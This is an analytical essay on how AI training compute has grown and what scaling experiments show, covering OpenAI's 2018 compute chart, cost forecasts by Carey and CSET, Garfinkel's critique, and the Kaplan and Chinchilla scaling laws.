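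Compute also increased alongside better algorithms. The groups with the most chips tended to employ strong researchers, and they probably saved their longest runs for their most promising designs. A regression can't separate the effect of such a model's compute from the effect of its design. Including the year as a variable helps account for ideas that everyone adopts at the same time, but not for differences between groups in the same year. The year variable also captures the effects of anything else that changed over time, including extra training images.

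Thompson and colleagues raised a related possibility, that finding better algorithms may take more compute. If researchers discover good designs by training thousands of candidates, part of what the year term measures is the effect of compute that the totals for final training runs leave out.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training one design at several sizes, with everything else held fixed, and measuring how the error changes. These experiments often suggest that reducing error takes less compute than the trend for the whole field implies. For NASNet, an image classifier, the exponent was only 5.3, so halving the error would take about 40 times the compute, rather than thousands of times.

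Thompson and colleagues replied in their revision that such results can mislead, because a design may get much worse when made smaller. They calculated that if NASNet kept improving at this rate, a version with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. They took the absence of such a result as a sign that NASNet doesn't scale up that well. That is plausible, but it is also possible that nobody tried to train a version that large.

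A critic in the Alignment Forum discussion *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* was unimpressed by this addition but conceded that the revision acknowledged earlier research on scaling.

A more convincing test would try both old and new methods with both small and large amounts of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a study that did this for linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling, by running new software on old computers and old software on new ones. The researchers found that the computers had become about 20 times faster and the software about 9 times faster, or about 50 times for a harder version of the problem. For neural networks, training 2012 designs with today's compute would be the expensive part.

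## What did readers conclude about scaling, and were they right?

OpenAI took its 2018 chart of training compute as a reason to prepare for much stronger AI, while some readers thought it meant that progress would soon slow. The doubters were right that compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months, but bigger models did keep getting better, as OpenAI expected. The chart was weak evidence for that improvement, and stronger evidence came from controlled experiments.

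### OpenAI's own reading

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". OpenAI therefore thought that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of 2018. It acknowledged that massive compute sometimes only exposes an algorithm's faults, and that no one can tell from past growth how long growth will continue. But it argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it urgent to address safety and misuse.

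That argument needs only a plausible risk, so slower growth doesn't refute it. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a firmer prediction. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports that he told a House committee hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing kinds of hardware. If it had, compute would have grown about 200,000-fold by 2023. It actually grew a little over 3,000-fold in the nearly eight years from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4.

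### When would the money run out?

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey asked in a guest post for AI Impacts how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. At Google's public rental price, the final run alone would have cost $35 million, but he guessed that Google's own cost was about a tenth of that.

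He assumed a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he assumed $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. If *h* is the number of years in which the price falls tenfold, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every

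1 / (1/0.97 − 1/*h*) years

In this step, Carey used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, but it is the number of years per tenfold increase. Correcting this small error shortens his estimates by a few months.

| Who pays | Largest budget | Time left, as published | Time left, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

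He extended the upper limit to about ten years in case specialised chips made compute another 1,000 times cheaper. His price assumptions have held up fairly well. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Carey was right that the trend had to end, and he called his figures upper bounds. But the trend ended long before those bounds. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million, less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

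Lohn and Musser (2022), in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, made a similar calculation for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They put the price of a petaflop/s-day at about $450, the cost of renting a Google TPU and running it at full speed for 57 hours. They then extended OpenAI's trend line and looked for public projects that had cost as much as the predicted model would.

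| Date | Cost of the largest model on the trend line | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

Neither cheaper computing nor mistakes in the comparisons would change these dates much. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, which was faster than in the recent past, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2% of GDP, while Carey's figures imply that all of NASA peaked at about 0.55%. Using the lower share would move the Apollo date earlier by two doublings, or about seven months.

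Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They weren't quite consistent about whether it had. They wrote that the trend had continued more or less without interruption up to GPT-3, but also reported that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, less than a fifth of the 20,000 on their trend line.

They expected the supply of chips to run out at about the same time as the money. They estimated that data centres were buying at most 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted about three years. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every one of those chips for three years. They thought traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 4,480 GPUs, and a single copy took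 up 280 of them.

Engineers have since found ways around the traffic problem. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips by March 2025, about 45 times as many as Megatron-Turing used. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Lohn and Musser were right about the trend, but even a much slower one left plenty of room for growth. Their advice that governments should prioritize talent over outspending rivals on compute therefore looks weaker than it did in 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) forecast that private companies alone could pay for another huge increase in compute. After allowing for better algorithms, it thought models could eventually have a million times the effective compute of GPT-4.

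### What the largest runs cost now

Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but one can estimate it from their hardware. Grok 4's estimated compute is about what Colossus could do in 90 days, and Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. If that cost is spread over the three-year lifespan that Lohn and Musser used, 90 days comes to nearly $600 million, before electricity and staff. Renting the same compute at CSET's price of $450 per petaflop/s-day would have cost $2.6 billion.

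The lower figure fits what is known about OpenAI, which spent about $480 million on all its final training runs in 2024. Only an upper range is available for 2026, because Epoch AI knew of no run larger than Grok 4's as of July. A 90-day run using all of Meta's Prometheus, the largest data centre in May, would cost a little over $2 billion at Colossus's cost per unit of computing power. Newer chips probably lower that cost.

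Even $2 billion is only a tenth of what Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment. OpenAI's projected $9 billion for research compute in 2025 suggests that the money has gone into more than single runs.

### Did the chart make powerful AI look nearer or further away?

Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post for AI Impacts, reversed OpenAI's argument. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, he reasoned, they had overestimated both how much progress each unit of compute produced and how long the growth could last. He noted that people in other fields nearly always see fast-growing research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that exponentially growing budgets have produced only steady progress in new drugs.

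The argument is easy to put into numbers:

progress per year = progress per doubling of compute × doublings per year

Someone who watched AI improve up to 2018 and assumed that compute was doubling every two years would have overestimated how much each doubling contributed. OpenAI's chart shows about 3.5 doublings a year, seven times as many as they assumed, so each one must have produced only a seventh as much of the progress they observed. If growth then slowed to one doubling every six months, yearly progress due to compute would fall by more than two-fifths.

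The opposite case starts from a fixed compute target. Carey took estimates of how many operations per second it would take to simulate a human brain and multiplied them by the length of a childhood. His median figure was 10^18 FLOP/s. Eighteen years at that rate comes to about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3,500 times what AlphaGo Zero used. Reaching that total takes nearly 12 doublings, which is a little over three years on OpenAI's trend and more than 23 years if compute doubles every two years. For someone who believes in such a target, the chart was a reason to expect AI sooner.

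*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, defended this second view. It treated a system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. It accepted that the chart was probably a reason to think less of current algorithms, though capability was hard to measure and might be somewhat higher than it looked. But it argued that this was no reason to expect less of AI overall, because compute might soon pass the level of a human brain. The post put AlphaZero at about the level of a blackbird, based on numbers of brain cells, so the most impressive results might come late. A commenter replied that many researchers have a fair sense of how capable current systems are, and that anyone who bases forecasts on that sense should move their dates later. The post's author agreed that Garfinkel would be right if people had known how far AI had come and how fast it was advancing.

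I think the commenter identified the real disagreement, which is about what a forecaster already knows.

 

The brain estimates Carey collected are so uncertain, ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, that simulating a childhood could take anywhere from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had already used more than the lowest figure, and no training run will reach the highest for decades. Grok 4 used about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, which is close to the median, but it came about seven years after Carey wrote, not within the 3.5 he allowed. We can't infer much from this about whether Grok 4 matches an 18-year-old, because Carey's comparison assumed an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

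Garfinkel's logic holds for anyone who forecasts from results, and the growth of compute did slow. But he also expected progress to slow soon and AI to look underwhelming when it did, which hasn't happened. Language models have gone from curiosities to tools that programmers and scientists use every day. Even at the slower rate, compute doubled two or more times a year, algorithms improved, and reasoning models provided a new way to use compute. Garfinkel's forecast was conditional on no major change of this kind.

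### The case for new chips

David Patterson, a pioneer of processor design who worked at Berkeley and Google, argued in talks in 2018 that ordinary processors had almost stopped improving. According to IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It’s Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018), he said the speed of a single program had risen by only 3% in the previous year. Machine learning, meanwhile, was "ravenous for computing".

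Patterson (2018), in *A new golden age for computer architecture*, said demand for training compute was growing tenfold a year, the same rate OpenAI gave. He concluded that the industry should design chips for particular kinds of work, and counted at least 45 startups trying to do so for machine learning. Like Dean, he worked for a company that made such chips. But his argument only requires that customers want more operations than ordinary processors can supply, regardless of how much progress each operation produces.

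He also predicted that chips and supercomputers for machine learning would improve faster than Moore's original 1965 forecast of a doubling every year. He was right about supercomputers, since the speed of the leading AI systems has doubled every nine months, but chips have improved more slowly.

### What the trend charts lacked

OpenAI's chart plots compute against date but doesn't measure performance, so readers had to know already that AlphaGo Zero was more impressive than AlexNet. The two systems also did different jobs, with different methods, five years apart. The chart shows that compute use rose while AI improved. Finding out what more compute does requires training one method at many sizes and keeping everything else as constant as possible.

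Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu had done much of this before OpenAI's post appeared. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition and trained them on subsets of each training set, starting with 0.1% of the data or less and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that worked best, then measured that model's error on the same held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

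Once there was enough data to learn anything useful, the error followed a power law:

error = α × (number of training examples)^β

The exponent β is negative, and it sets how steeply the error falls.

| Task | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | about 220 times |
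| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Images, top-1 error | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Images, top-5 error | −0.488 | 4 times |

The gains from scaling were predictable but often tiny. Theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would make progress take far fewer resources. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve but didn't make it steeper. For example, two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent.

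The Baidu team varied the amount of data, not compute directly, but their results imply a rough estimate for compute. The size of the best image model grew as the number of images to the power of 0.573. If compute is proportional to the number of images times model size, halving the top-1 error takes about 34 times as much compute. This is close to the 40 times that Thompson and colleagues cite for NASNet, and far below their estimates for the field as a whole.

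In the follow-up *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos used these curves to estimate that reaching the error rates experts considered desirable would take 33 to 971 times more data and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. They predicted that models would easily reach hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-3, released the next year, had 175 billion, so the forecast of model size from the curves was better than most people would have made in 2019.

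### Scaling laws for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) added compute as a variable. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the shape of the networks, the batch size and the length of training. They measured error by the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next.

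| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

Each row assumes that nothing else limits the model's performance. The compute trend held over about eight orders of magnitude with no sign of bending. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. These results supplied the evidence that OpenAI's claim about predictable improvement had lacked, at least for one kind of model and one measure.

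It also supports Garfinkel's suspicion about returns. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and halving the loss would take a million times the compute, if it is possible at all. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss.

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues also recommended a model about five times larger and only twice as much data. They noticed that this conflicted with another of their formulas, which required data to grow much faster to keep large models from overfitting (learning the quirks of the training text). They expected their laws to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten.

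### The correction of 2022

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In some experiments, they fixed the compute budget and varied model size to see which size had the lowest loss. They found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so with 100 times the compute, a developer should make the model 10 times larger and use 10 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues' rule would make it 29 times larger with only 3.5 times the data.

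They tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but over four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. A chart of training compute like OpenAI's would show the two models at almost the same height.

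The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier mistake to Kaplan and colleagues extrapolating from the early part of their training runs. This made large models with little training look better than they were.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' correction and found that their published formula doesn't fit it well. But the rule that data and parameters should grow together has held up in later work, according to the survey.

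The two rules give very different compute and cost estimates for very large models. Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's 2020 equations to estimate that a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times larger than GPT-3, would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same model would take over 900 times as much compute and cost nearly $200 billion.

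Developers often depart from Chinchilla's ratio because it minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. The smallest LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. This took more training compute than a larger model would have needed to reach the same loss, but the smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Did the experiments grow out of the trend reports?

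Hestness and colleagues' 2017 Baidu paper came out five months before OpenAI's post, so the post can't have influenced it. Any influence probably ran the other way or came through shared experience. The Baidu paper cites earlier speech-recognition work by Amodei and others, in which error fell along a power law as the training data grew. Amodei later co-wrote OpenAI's post, so he had already seen predictable scaling in an experiment when he claimed it for compute.

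The trend reports' link to Kaplan and colleagues' paper is also mostly through people. Amodei co-wrote the paper and Hernandez gave feedback on it. It also states compute in petaflop/s-days. But its discussion of related work covers earlier scaling experiments and theory and mentions no trend report, and its conclusions rest on its own training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues, who re-examined Kaplan's result, also based their conclusions on their own training runs. The people who relied on the trend reports were mainly forecasters and policy analysts such as Carey, Garfinkel, and Lohn and Musser.

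### Where the sceptics have a point

Important work doesn't always need enormous computers, and the scaling experiments don't show otherwise. Choosing a problem carefully can achieve more than training a larger model. OpenAI had already listed important results that used little compute, and Lohn and Musser added AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They thought its training, which took a few weeks on 16 TPUs, had probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

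Scaling also has diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues said. They added that nobody yet knew whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. In an example CSET later gave, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. If each further tenfold increase removed the same proportion of failures, about 82% of a $1 billion model's programs would pass.

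Whether that is worth the money depends on the use. If a job needs ten such programs to all work, and failures are independent, raising the pass rate from 65% to 75% roughly quadruples the chance of success, from about 1.3% to 5.6%. A small gain on a test can therefore matter a lot to someone who needs long chains of correct work, but very little to someone who can check and fix each program by hand.

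CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* concluded that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. As a forecast this was premature, because training runs have grown a great deal since. A similar argument has returned now that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which could suggest that enlarging the first stage of training is no longer worthwhile. Epoch AI, however, expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

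The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Loss may still fall smoothly as training runs get larger, even if a developer gets more for its money from reinforcement learning or from letting a model work longer on each question. Settling the disagreement would require results from the same training method at several of the largest sizes, along with the compute used for each, and the companies that could run that experiment no longer publish those figures.
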